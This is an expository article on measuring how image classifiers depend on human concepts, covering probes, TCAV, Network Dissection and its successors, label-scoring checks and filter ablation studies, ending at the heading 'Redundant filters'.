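# Measuring how strongly a vision model depends on human concepts: filter-level tests and concept activation vectors

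## What it means for an image classifier to depend on a concept

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as zebra, taxi or fire engine. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with constants called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network gives the right class for most of a large collection of labelled pictures. Nobody writes down the rule the network ends up applying, but the people who build or use it still want to know whether its answers depend on things they have words for, such as stripes, a pen mark beside a mole, or the sex of a patient. Since about 2017 researchers have developed methods to measure this dependence. How useful a measurement is will vary with what one means by "depend", because the word has several meanings and a classifier can depend on a concept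 in one sense but not in another.

### From pixels to class scores

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Researchers built most of these methods for convolutional networks, whose first layer consists of dozens of filters, also called units or channels. Each filter is a small grid of weights, perhaps three pixels by three. At every position in the image, the network multiplies the pixel values by the filter's weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The results form a map of how strongly the filter responds at each place. For instance, a filter with negative weights on its left side and positive ones on its right responds strongly to edges where a dark area has a bright one to its right. Filters in the second layer do the same with the first layer's maps, so they can respond to combinations of edges, and filters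 several layers up can respond to textures, wheels or heads. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) treats the filter as the smallest part of such a network that can represent a concept.

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for one picture. A layer with 512 filters and maps of 14 by 14 positions produces 100,352 of them, which can be treated as a single point in a space of 100,352 dimensions. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) divides a network at such a layer into an encoder, which turns pixels into a point, and a head, which turns the point into a class. It also describes the working assumption of much of the field, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent a concept as a direction in the space, so an analyst can measure how far a picture's activations lie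 along that direction.

The head outputs one number per class, called the logit. The logit of class *k* is *w*ₖ · *a* + *b*ₖ, where *a* stands for the activations of the last layer before the output. Each activation is multiplied by a weight specific to that class, and the products are added together with a constant. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest logit is the model's answer. The zebra logit can therefore change considerably without changing the answer.

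A gradient gives, for each activation, the rate at which a logit changes when that activation alone increases slightly. If the rate is 2, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.02. When a step changes several activations at once, the logit changes by about the sum of each rate times the change in its activation. With rates of 2 and −1, a step of length 0.01 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) raises the logit by about 0.01 × (2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8) = 0.004. These results are approximate because the rates are those at this picture's activations, and a larger step can reach a region where they differ.

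### What a heatmap leaves open

One can also take the gradient with respect to the pixels and colour each pixel by its rate, which produces a heatmap, or saliency map. There are many refined versions. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe a network that labelled a photograph "Northern Flicker", a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap highlighted the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether the network had used the colour, the shape or both. For a model that estimates age from faces, the heatmaps centred on the eyes for a small child, a young adult and a person over sixty, although the features the model used ranged from large round irises to wrinkles. The same problem arises with a zebra, because its stripes, coat colour and outline share the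 same pixels.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained classifiers on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption at the bottom, so that a network could use the picture, the caption or both. They tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out which they used. Fifty online workers then studied heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption had been. The workers correctly identified which was more important 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

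Achtibat and colleagues report more favorable results for some heatmaps. One of their two classifiers had learned to use a thick black border around the image. With the best of the four heatmap methods, participants noticed the border's influence in 75% of the cases where it existed, but correctly ruled it out in only 53% of the cases where it did not. When participants also saw sample pictures of what the important filters respond to (the team's own method), these figures rose to 89% and 73%. A border is about the easiest cue for a heatmap to show, because it occupies its own part of the picture. *FaCT* (2025) and *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) are among the newer papers that still start from the same complaint.

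In concept-based methods, the analyst first names a property and then tests the network for it. A concept here is a property that people can name and recognise in images, and in practice the analyst defines it by labelling or collecting images. Labelling the exact pixels that are striped in each picture takes the most work. Network Dissection, a method for matching filters to concepts, uses such labels. Labelling whole images as striped or not striped takes less work, and collecting a small set of examples takes the least. Kim and colleagues got usable results for some concepts from 30 pictures found with a search engine, with random pictures for contrast. The images used to test a trained network for a concept are called the probe dataset, and they usually do not come from the network's training data. However the analyst defines the concept, the test concerns whatever the examples have in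 common, so if every "striped" example is a shirt, the concept under test is partly "shirt".

### Four questions about a zebra and its stripes

*Best of both worlds* (2021) scored a classifier's zebra class against a list of concepts and reported that the model seemed to rely mostly on the presence of an animal and on stripes, and to a lesser extent on grassy backgrounds. To say that a model "relies on stripes" could mean any of four things.

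1. Encoding: can one read from a layer's activations whether the picture contains stripes?
2. Sensitivity: if the activations move slightly in the "striped" direction, does the zebra logit change?
3. Image effect: if someone adds stripes to the animal in the picture, or paints them out, does the output change?
4. Necessity: would the classifier still answer "zebra" if it had no stripes to go on?

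The usual test for encoding is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict from a layer's activations whether the concept is present. It computes one weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. If it does well on pictures it was not trained on, the concept is linearly decodable from that layer. The probe is kept simple because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise even where the layer holds no information about the concept.

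A failed probe does not prove that a layer lacks the information either. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, separate information that a layer contains from information that a given kind of readout can recover. Suppose a layer stores only the square of the angle at which stripes lean, with leftward angles negative. The layer then contains information about how far the stripes lean, but no readout can tell left from right. In their version, the quantity being squared follows a normal distribution, and they prove that the best possible estimate of that quantity is no better than always guessing its average.

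Evidence that a network encodes a concept is only weak evidence that its output depends on that concept. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated 100,000 pictures of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, with no property predicting the others. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50, two standard convolutional networks of the time, to classify one property while ignoring the other two. Linear probes could still decode the ignored properties from the upper layers with above-chance accuracy. A probe could even recover colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights, which had not learned any task for which it could be using colour.

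*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the mechanism with a tiny network that takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and computes three intermediate values: *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output weights on these values are 0, 1 and 0. A probe on the first value recovers *i* + *j* without error, yet changing that value has no effect on the output. Changing *i* in the input does affect the output, through the middle value. So a network can have zero sensitivity at one place and still show a large image effect, because the information can take another route.

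Both kinds of mismatch occur in a trained vision model. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and passes information between them, to count black shapes on a grid. They then copied activations from the run on one picture into the run on another and checked whether the model's count changed. In the final layers, probes on the patches containing shapes gave the correct total more than 90% of the time, but copying those patches' activations no longer altered the answer. In the middle layers, probes on the same patches did much worse, yet copying the activations of one patch could change the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by the last layers the network has stopped carrying information from the patches to the summary token that gives the answer. Because the evidence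 comes from one model and 20 pairs of synthetic pictures, it shows that decodability and causal effect can diverge but not how often they do.

Sensitivity and image effect can differ for another reason. A gradient describes a vanishingly small step, while painting stripes onto a horse is a large one. Let *s* be the strength of "striped" in some layer, and suppose the head raises the zebra logit by *s* until *s* reaches 1, then lowers it at the same rate. A picture with faint stripes (*s* = 0.5) has a positive sensitivity, but replacing them with bold ones (*s* = 1.5) leaves the logit unchanged. A real network has many thousands of such bends. A step along a direction in activation space may also lead to a combination of activations that no photograph would produce, in which case the sensitivity describes the network's behaviour on inputs it will never receive.

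Whether a network needs a cue is a separate question. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) re-examined a well-known experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the surface of a clock. Convolutional networks tended to name the texture's class, and many readers concluded that these networks rely on texture. Burgert and colleagues object that a cue can determine the answer in such images because it is conspicuous, even if the network could manage well without it. They instead suppressed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 80% of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but 28% when they cut the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. With a newer training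 recipe, the same architecture kept 62% under shuffling.

The contrast between 80% and 28% probably somewhat overstates how well the models do without texture, because by the paper's own measures the smoothing leaves about half of the texture in place, whereas the shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. It still seems clear that a model can favour one cue when cues conflict without needing that cue to classify correctly. Achtibat and colleagues found the same thing in a single photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. Filters that responded to the watermark contributed to the answer "safe", but when the team switched them off, the model still chose the right class from the remaining evidence.

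Tests of necessity also have a weakness, which researchers on language models described early. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from a model's activations and measures the effect on the main task. If performance doesn't drop, the model did not need the property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) warns against concluding that a property is important because performance drops when it is removed. Removing stripes from an image classifier's activations may well remove other information stored with them.

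### Reading a sensitivity score, and faithfulness

TCAV, the best-known concept score, measures sensitivity. It records for how many pictures of a class the logit would rise with a small step towards the concept. Kim and colleagues, who introduced it, define it this way, but they also describe it as quantifying how "important" a concept is to a classification and how much "influence" stripes have on the prediction of zebra. These words are natural, but a reader may take the score as an answer to all four questions. Someone who learns that "striped" has a high score for "zebra" may conclude that the network recognises stripes, that it would call a striped horse a zebra, and that it would fail on a zebra without stripes, though the score measures none of these. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022), a review that shares an author with the original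 paper, describes the score more narrowly, as a test of whether a concept is related to the prediction. It adds that the concept that matters most may be one that nobody thought to test.

The direction an analyst finds may also differ from the concept the analyst meant. Lee and colleagues note that a probe may pick up a mere correlation between activations and the concept. Zebra photographs, for example, tend to contain savannah as well as stripes, and concepts confounded in this way can share a direction.

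Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produces the model's output. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, treat it as independent of whether people can understand the explanation, and they add that people may find an explanation easier to understand when it matches what they already expected. For example, people would readily accept that a network recognises zebras by their stripes, but their acceptance is no evidence that the network does so.

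Faithfulness also depends on what a sensitivity score is taken to mean. A score can report a derivative accurately and still be misleading as an account of what the classifier relies on. Testing a claim about reliance requires changing the image or the activations and comparing the result with what the score predicted. A good result for one concept does not show that the score is faithful for another. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) tested explanations of medical images in terms of lesions and blood vessels, and found that their faithfulness varied with the concept and with the system that generated the explanations.

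## Matching filters to labelled concepts

Several methods name a network's filters after human concepts, one filter at a time. They compare the parts of an image where a filter responds strongly with the parts people have labelled as a concept, and give the filter that concept's name if the two coincide often enough. This provides evidence about whether the network encodes the concept. The test is stricter than a linear probe because a single filter has to track the concept by itself.

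### How Network Dissection scores a filter

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) first merged five existing image collections into Broden, a probe dataset labelled with 1,197 concepts. These include textures, materials, objects, parts of objects, scenes and eleven colours. For most concepts, annotators had outlined the exact pixels. Texture and scene labels apply to a whole image, and a program assigned the colour names. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

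Network Dissection then ran every Broden image through a trained network and recorded each filter's activation map. For each filter, it computed a separate threshold *T* that the filter's activations exceed at only 0.5% of all positions across all images, so having larger activations overall does not give a filter an advantage.

A map from an upper layer may have only 14 by 14 positions, while the labels follow individual pixels. Bau and colleagues therefore stretched the map to the size of the labelled image and filled in the new positions with weighted averages of the nearest old ones (bilinear interpolation). The pixels at or above *T* form the filter's mask, *M*, and the pixels with the concept's label form the concept's mask, *L*. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

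IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|

The numerator of the IoU adds up, over the images, the pixels that lie in both masks, and the denominator adds up the pixels that lie in at least one. The sums include only images with at least one label in the concept's category, so an image with no object labels does not count against an object filter. Each filter gets the label with the highest IoU, and it counts as a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04. Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by counting its unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that have at least one detector, so five dog filters add one to the count.

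Suppose a filter is active on 200 pixels, the "wheel" label covers 300, and they overlap on 50. The union is 200 + 300 − 50 = 450 pixels, so the IoU is 50/450, or about 0.11. The filter counts as a wheel detector, although three quarters of its active area is outside the wheels and it misses five sixths of the wheel area.

The philosopher Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, considers these standards much too low. He points out that even the best examples in the original paper reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and that the paper does not justify the cutoff of 0.04. The activation threshold explains part of the low scores. It makes each filter active on about 0.5% of the pixels, so the IoU for a concept that fills 5% of them cannot exceed about 0.1, even if the filter responds to nothing else. The cutoff is also well above chance, since a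 filter that was active at random places would on average score below 0.005 for a concept of any size. However, choosing the best of more than a thousand concepts favours lucky matches, especially for concepts with few images. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The method therefore seems better suited to comparing networks than to supporting a claim such as "this filter detects wheels".

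### Detectors across layers and networks

The comparisons cover convolutional networks of the mid-2010s. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more detectors of objects and parts appeared in the fifth and last convolutional layer. AlexNet had more unique detectors when trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes such as kitchens and coasts, than when trained on ImageNet's object classes. Bau and colleagues suggest that because a scene consists of several objects, a network learning to recognise scenes may benefit from more object detectors.

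*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the same work, ranks the last convolutional layers of five architectures by number of unique detectors. ResNet comes first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This order partly reflects how many filters each layer has, and VGG has the most unique detectors per filter. Widening AlexNet's last layer from 256 to 768 filters produced more unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few.

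The training task affected which detectors a network had. Networks that learned without human labels, for instance by solving picture puzzles, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. One such network, which learned to colour in grey photographs, had almost no colour detectors, which is unsurprising because its inputs contained no colour. When Zhou and colleagues continued training an ImageNet-trained network on Places, a filter that had matched white dogs came to match waterfalls.

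Bau and colleagues tested whether any direction in activation space would match some concept, given a thousand to search through. They rotated the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each of the 256 new units was a random mixture of all 256 filters. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it, but the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the layers above a rotated and an unrotated version, and the two networks reached accuracies of 51.7% and 51.9%. Individual filters therefore match nameable concepts more often than random directions do, but a network can be about as accurate without this alignment.

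Online workers also checked the labels by looking at the 15 image patches that a filter responded to most strongly and judging whether a phrase described most of them. For the last layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively. These percentages cover only filters that people had already found interpretable, which were 194 of 256 in the last layer.

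Some of the disagreements were about vocabulary. For example, people described one filter as "horizontal lines", while its automatic label was "crosswalk". Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a filter will score badly if it tracks something people recognise but Broden lacks, so a low IoU does not show that a filter is meaningless.

### Concepts spread over several filters

The match between filters and concepts is also far from one to one. On Freiesleben's reading of the results, only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any filter in the ResNet, while as many as 37 filters match "airplane". Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, dropped the assumption that each concept has its own filter. For each of 682 concepts with pixel labels, they learned one weight for every filter in a layer. A pixel's score is the sum of the weights of the filters active there, and the pixel counts as part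 of the concept if the score is positive. For example, if a fur filter had a weight of 2 for "dog" and a grass filter −3, a pixel where only these two are active would score −1 and not count as part of the dog. Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights and chose the best single filter for each concept on one part of Broden, then computed the IoU for both methods on another. In a second task, they predicted only whether an image contained the concept.

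In AlexNet's first layer, weighted combinations of filters outlined 92% of the concepts at least as well as the best single filter did. In the last convolutional layer, the share was 76%. For predicting whether a concept was present, it was between 85% and 90% in every layer. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training images or very small objects, so the combinations may have failed there for lack of data. In the last layer, adding filters to a combination stopped improving the IoU at about 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

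Fong and Vedaldi also computed a separate IoU for each image. For "dog" and "train", the best single filter scored zero on many of the images that contained the concept, often because it wasn't active anywhere in the image. These zero scores are hard to see in Network Dissection's IoU, which pools all images. They are even harder to see in a gallery of the images that activate a filter most, because the gallery leaves out the images where the filter scored zero.

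A single filter could also match several concepts. In the first layer, about 15% of filters were the best single filter for at least 20 concepts each, but that layer has so few filters that the average is nearly eleven concepts per filter. A clearer example is a filter in the last layer that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. It could be described as a filter that three concepts share, or as a filter for a fourth concept, "torso of a farm animal", that has no label in Broden.

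These results are compatible with the rotation experiment because the two studies compared single filters with different kinds of mixtures. Bau and colleagues found that single filters matched more concepts than random mixtures did, while Fong and Vedaldi found that a mixture fitted to a concept usually matched it better than a single filter did. A fitted mixture is a kind of linear probe, so it cannot show that later layers combine the filters in that way. The weights for a concept also form a direction in activation space, which is the idea behind concept activation vectors.

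### Labels with AND, OR and NOT

One can also combine several concepts to fit a single filter. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) described one filter as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", meaning it is active on water that isn't blue. They studied the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places. For each filter, they started with the single concepts that had the highest IoU, added another concept to each using AND, OR or NOT, kept the ten best formulas, and repeated the step. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts.

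One filter had the label "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. A longer formula that added pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other grounds, but excluded football fields, raised the IoU to 0.17. This suggests that the filter responds to sports grounds in general. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 filters and their formulas by hand. They judged that 69% tracked a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated things. This distinction depends on someone noticing what the concepts have in common. For example, the concepts in "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seem unrelated unless one notices that all three have vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

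The average IoU is still below 0.1, and even the improvement is hard to interpret. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, point out that the search maximises the same score used to evaluate its result. A search over formulas of up to three concepts includes every single concept, so its best IoU can't be lower than that of the best single concept. They proposed another measure, detection accuracy, which is the share of images containing the labelled concept in which the filter's active area overlaps it. By this measure, the single-concept label scored higher than the three-concept formula for 54% to 56% of filters in three of the four networks they tested, and for 38% in the fourth, AlexNet.

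The search can also miss the best formula, because it discards all but a few candidates at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU, although the formula can still only contain labelled concepts.

### Labels from image-text models

Outlining objects in thousands of pictures is expensive, so more recent methods use models such as CLIP instead. CLIP learned from images and their captions to place a picture and a fitting description close together in a shared space. One of these methods, CLIP-Dissect, uses such a model instead of human labels to estimate how well each candidate concept fits each probe image.

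Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, start from the images that activate a filter most. They crop each image to the part that mattered for the filter, turn the crops into vectors with a CLIP-type model, and average the vectors. About 30 crops per filter were enough for the average to settle. Because the model places images and text in the same space, this average can be compared with the vector for any phrase. They measure similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, then subtract the filter's similarity to an empty phrase. The filter gets the best-fitting label from a list, or none if no label fits better than the empty phrase.

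This method lets users search a network as they would a photo library. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a search for "watermark" found filters that respond to watermarks and other text laid over a picture. The layer before the output had more than a hundred filters related to dogs, but no filter matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford. Some filters relevant to the class "ox" matched nothing on the list. Dreyer and colleagues looked at the images for these filters and found an Indian person, palm trees and a watermark, which happen to appear with oxen in the training data.

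The labels depend less on the vocabulary here, since a concept can be added by typing a phrase. But they now depend on how well the image-text model represents the subject, and they are based only on the pictures that activate a filter most. Like the galleries that Fong and Vedaldi criticised, they may therefore provide little information about pictures that contain the concept but don't activate the filter.

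### Which scores notice a wrong label

There are many ways to label a filter and nearly as many to score the label, so it matters whether the scores distinguish good labels from bad ones. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 of these scores. They illustrate the problem with a filter that is active on dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. They define recall as the share of the filter's active images that fit the label, and precision as the share of the labelled images in which the filter is active. Recall is the same for "animal" as for "pet", so it cannot detect that a label is too general. Precision is the same for "dog" as for "pet", so it cannot detect that a label is too specific. IoU distinguishes all three labels, giving "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

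Their two checks turn this into a general test. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the correct concept labels for a unit. The extra labels test adds the label to random inputs until it is about twice as common. A sound score should drop in both tests, and they counted any drop of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of ten scores, the table shows the share of units for which the score dropped, averaged over several vision and language models.

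| Score | What it measures | Half the labels deleted | Number of labels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | how closely activation and label vary together | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | the angle between the list of activations and the list of labels | 99% | 99% |
| AUPRC | area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare concepts | 96% | 99% |
| F1 | a balance of precision and recall | 94% | 100% |
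| IoU | overlap divided by union | 94% | 100% |
| Recall | share of active inputs that have the label | 99% | 0% |
| AUC | how well one quantity separates two groups | 95% | 59% |
| Precision | share of labelled inputs on which the unit is active | 46% | 100% |
| Mean activation difference | average activation with the label minus average without | 60% | 99% |
| Accuracy | share of inputs on which activity and label agree | 24% | 70% |

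The first five passed, scoring above 90% on both checks and on a theoretical version with idealised units. Eleven others failed, and two were inconclusive. The main cause of failure is that concepts are rare. Suppose a concept occurs in 10 of 10,000 images and a filter is active on exactly those ten. Deleting five of the labels lowers the accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995, because the labels and the filter still agree on the 9,990 images without the concept. The IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

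Network Dissection's main score passes, but its human check is close to a measure of recall, because workers saw only the patches that activate a filter most. The workers approved 71% of the labels, but many of those labels could still be too general. Detection accuracy has nearly the same formula as precision, so it is lenient towards labels that are too narrow. This leniency may explain part of the advantage that Makinwa and colleagues found for short labels.

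Passing the checks is only a minimum requirement, as Oikarinen and colleagues say. They also compared the scores on units whose correct label is known, such as output-layer units, which each represent a class. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation reached 0.88. IoU reached 0.81, hardly better than precision, which reached 0.80 but had failed the checks. They think IoU does worse than correlation because it reduces each activation to active or inactive and ignores its strength.

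### Why a match does not show use

Freiesleben holds that a part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or manipulating it changes what the concept contributes to the prediction. Matching tests only the first condition, so a filter that matches "grass" perfectly may still have no influence on any prediction. Conversely, the filters in the "ox" example had no label but were still relevant to the class.

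Mu and Andreas found that the better a formula fitted a filter, the more accurate the network tended to be on images where that filter was active (a correlation of 0.31). This is weak evidence that the network uses those filters, because clear pictures of familiar things could produce both a good match and a correct answer. In a language model, the same analysis gave a correlation of −0.60.

Dreyer and colleagues take a filter's label from its images and estimate its contribution to a decision separately, with the relevance method of Achtibat and colleagues. They warn that two filters with similar labels may affect the output differently, as filters for zebra stripes and fish stripes might in a network that has to tell the animals apart. To test the suspicious "ox" concepts, they generated pictures with no ox in them. A palm tree, a cart or an Indian person alone did not make the network's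 "ox" score resemble its score for real oxen. With all three in one picture, "ox" was among the top five answers more than half the time. This shows that the combination affects the output, but not which filters are responsible. Finding that out requires switching filters off and seeing which answers change.

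## Removing filters and tracing their effect on the decision

Ablation means switching off part of a trained network and measuring how its output changes. To ablate a filter, an analyst sets its whole activation map to zero for every image and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so later layers receive nothing from that filter. How important a filter seems depends on which output the analyst measures, so researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of filter.

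### Measuring the effect of one filter

A filter's effect on overall accuracy is the share of test images the network classifies correctly, minus the share it classifies correctly without the filter. Its effect on a class's accuracy is the same difference computed only over images of that class. If the test set contains equally many images of every class, the overall effect is the average of the class effects. The effect on a single image's logit is

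Δ = *z*(*x*) − *z*₋ᵢ(*x*)

where *z*(*x*) is the logit of the class of interest for image *x*, and *z*₋ᵢ(*x*) is the same logit with filter *i* switched off. A filter can add a good deal to the zebra logit on every zebra picture and still have no effect on accuracy.

Computing Δ for every filter in a layer of 512 takes 512 extra runs per image. Multiplying gradient by activation gives a faster estimate, because a single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all filters. If a filter's activation is *a* and the logit changes at a rate *g* as the activation changes, lowering the activation to zero should lower the logit by about *g* × *a*. With *a* = 2 and *g* = 0.5, the estimated effect is 1. For a whole map, the estimate is the sum of *g* × *a* over all positions. The estimate can be badly wrong because the gradient describes the effect of small changes, and switching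 a filter off can be a large one.

If a filter has zero activation on a picture, switching it off changes nothing, and gradient times activation is correctly zero. The gradient alone may still be large, which means that the logit would rise if the filter began to respond. TCAV also uses gradients without multiplying by the activation, but it takes them along a concept's direction instead of for one filter.

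A filter can be removed by setting its output to zero or by fixing it at another value, such as its average activation. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) compared these two methods in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Fixing filters at their averages did clearly more damage. This may be because many filters are inactive on most images, so fixing one at its average adds a little of its pattern to every image. Ablation results therefore depend on the replacement value, and most of the experiments below use zero.

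### The dispute over selective filters

Morcos and colleagues investigated whether a network depends most on the filters with the clearest preference for one class. They measured this preference with an index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the filter's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation over all other classes. A filter that averages 3 on zebras and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5. The index is 0 if the average is the same for every class and 1 if the filter is active for only one class.

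Morcos and colleagues switched off units one at a time in three networks: a simple network without convolutions trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They measured the damage as the rise in test loss, a measure of error that also reflects how confident the network is. In the digit network, a unit's class selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage from removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so more selective filters tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods that study highly selective units may be misleading, but they did not know whether the result would also hold for selectivity to features.

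Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied the same year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, which looked at individual classes. One of their networks was an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Removing a filter that responded to beds from its last convolutional layer lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a filter for waterfalls lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the filters in that layer, removal lowered accuracy in at least one class by over 10 points, while removing any single filter lowered overall accuracy by less than one point.

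These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing highly selective filters tended to affect overall accuracy less but to do more damage to the class affected most. Each class effect is measured on only 200 images, so some of the 365 will be large by chance, and picking the worst one overstates the damage. To check for this, the team also removed random directions in activation space and picked the worst class in the same way. Removing single filters did more damage to the worst class than removing random directions did, so chance does not explain the whole effect.

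A later experiment addressed a different question, which is whether a network has to learn selective filters in the first place. As Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out, ablation removes a filter from a network whose training assumed that the filter would be there. They instead changed the training objective to

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

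so that a negative α penalises selectivity during training and a positive α rewards it. With a suitable penalty, a ResNet-18 trained on a small version of ImageNet gained more than 2 points of test accuracy. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 was just as accurate with 2.5 times less selectivity, and lost about 2 points when its selectivity was 20 times lower. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every model. The penalty might simply have moved the selectivity from single filters into combinations of them, but their checks suggest that it reduced selectivity there too.

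These networks show that an accurate classifier does not need many class-selective filters. This is consistent with the finding about beds, because a network that has learned a bed filter may depend on it even though another network could do without one. Class selectivity also differs from matching a concept. A filter that responds only to trees would be active in dozens of scene classes, so its selectivity index would be low even though its concept label would be accurate.

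### From snow filters to ski resorts

A claim about concepts requires both a filter's ablation effect and its label. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, combined the two for a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 scene classes. They labelled the 512 filters of its last convolutional layer by IoU, using a program instead of human annotators to outline objects. They then removed each filter in turn and measured how well the network could still tell one class from all the others, a test on which guessing scores 50%.

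The four filters whose removal most lowered the network's score for "ski resort" had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four lowered that score from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important filters lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes only fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. Keeping those 20 filters and removing the other 492 left the ski resort score at 77.7%, although overall accuracy fell to 2.1%. To avoid selecting filters by luck, the filters were ranked on training images and their effects were measured on other images. The pattern held on average across all 365 classes. Removing a class's top 20 filters lowered its score to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

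The ablation shows that the "snow" filter matters for ski resorts, but it doesn't establish that the network recognises them partly by their snow. The label means that the filter tends to be active on snow. A filter can get this label with an IoU just above 4%, and it may also respond to clouds or white walls. Ablation removes all of these responses at once, so it can't show which one matters for the class. Another filter in the same network, labelled "airplane", had an IoU of 9.0%. A threshold on its activation could separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is good but leaves many mistakes. If removing this filter harmed the "runway" class, the airplanes would be the likely reason but not the only possible one.

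Bau and colleagues selected filters by the damage their removal caused and then read the labels. Predicting the damage from the labels would be more convincing, because people can find a reason why almost any outdoor concept belongs in a picture of a ski resort. Zhou and colleagues tried a similar prediction with five AlexNets trained from different starting weights. They trained a simple classifier on the filters of three networks to predict, from each filter's IoU with every concept, which class would suffer most from its removal. On the other two networks, the prediction was right for 38.67% of the filters. That is far better than guessing among 365 classes, so concept labels carry information about a filter's role. But class selectivity, which uses no concept labels, predicted the worst-hit class almost as well (38.08%).

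In a network that generates images, one can check whether a filter's label matches its effect by looking at the output. Bau and colleagues removed 20 "tree" filters from a network that generates pictures of churches. More than half of the tree pixels disappeared, and the network filled in the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden. Removing filters from a classifier shows only a change in class scores, so it is much harder to tell whether the network stopped detecting trees or something that usually accompanies them.

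### Redundant filters

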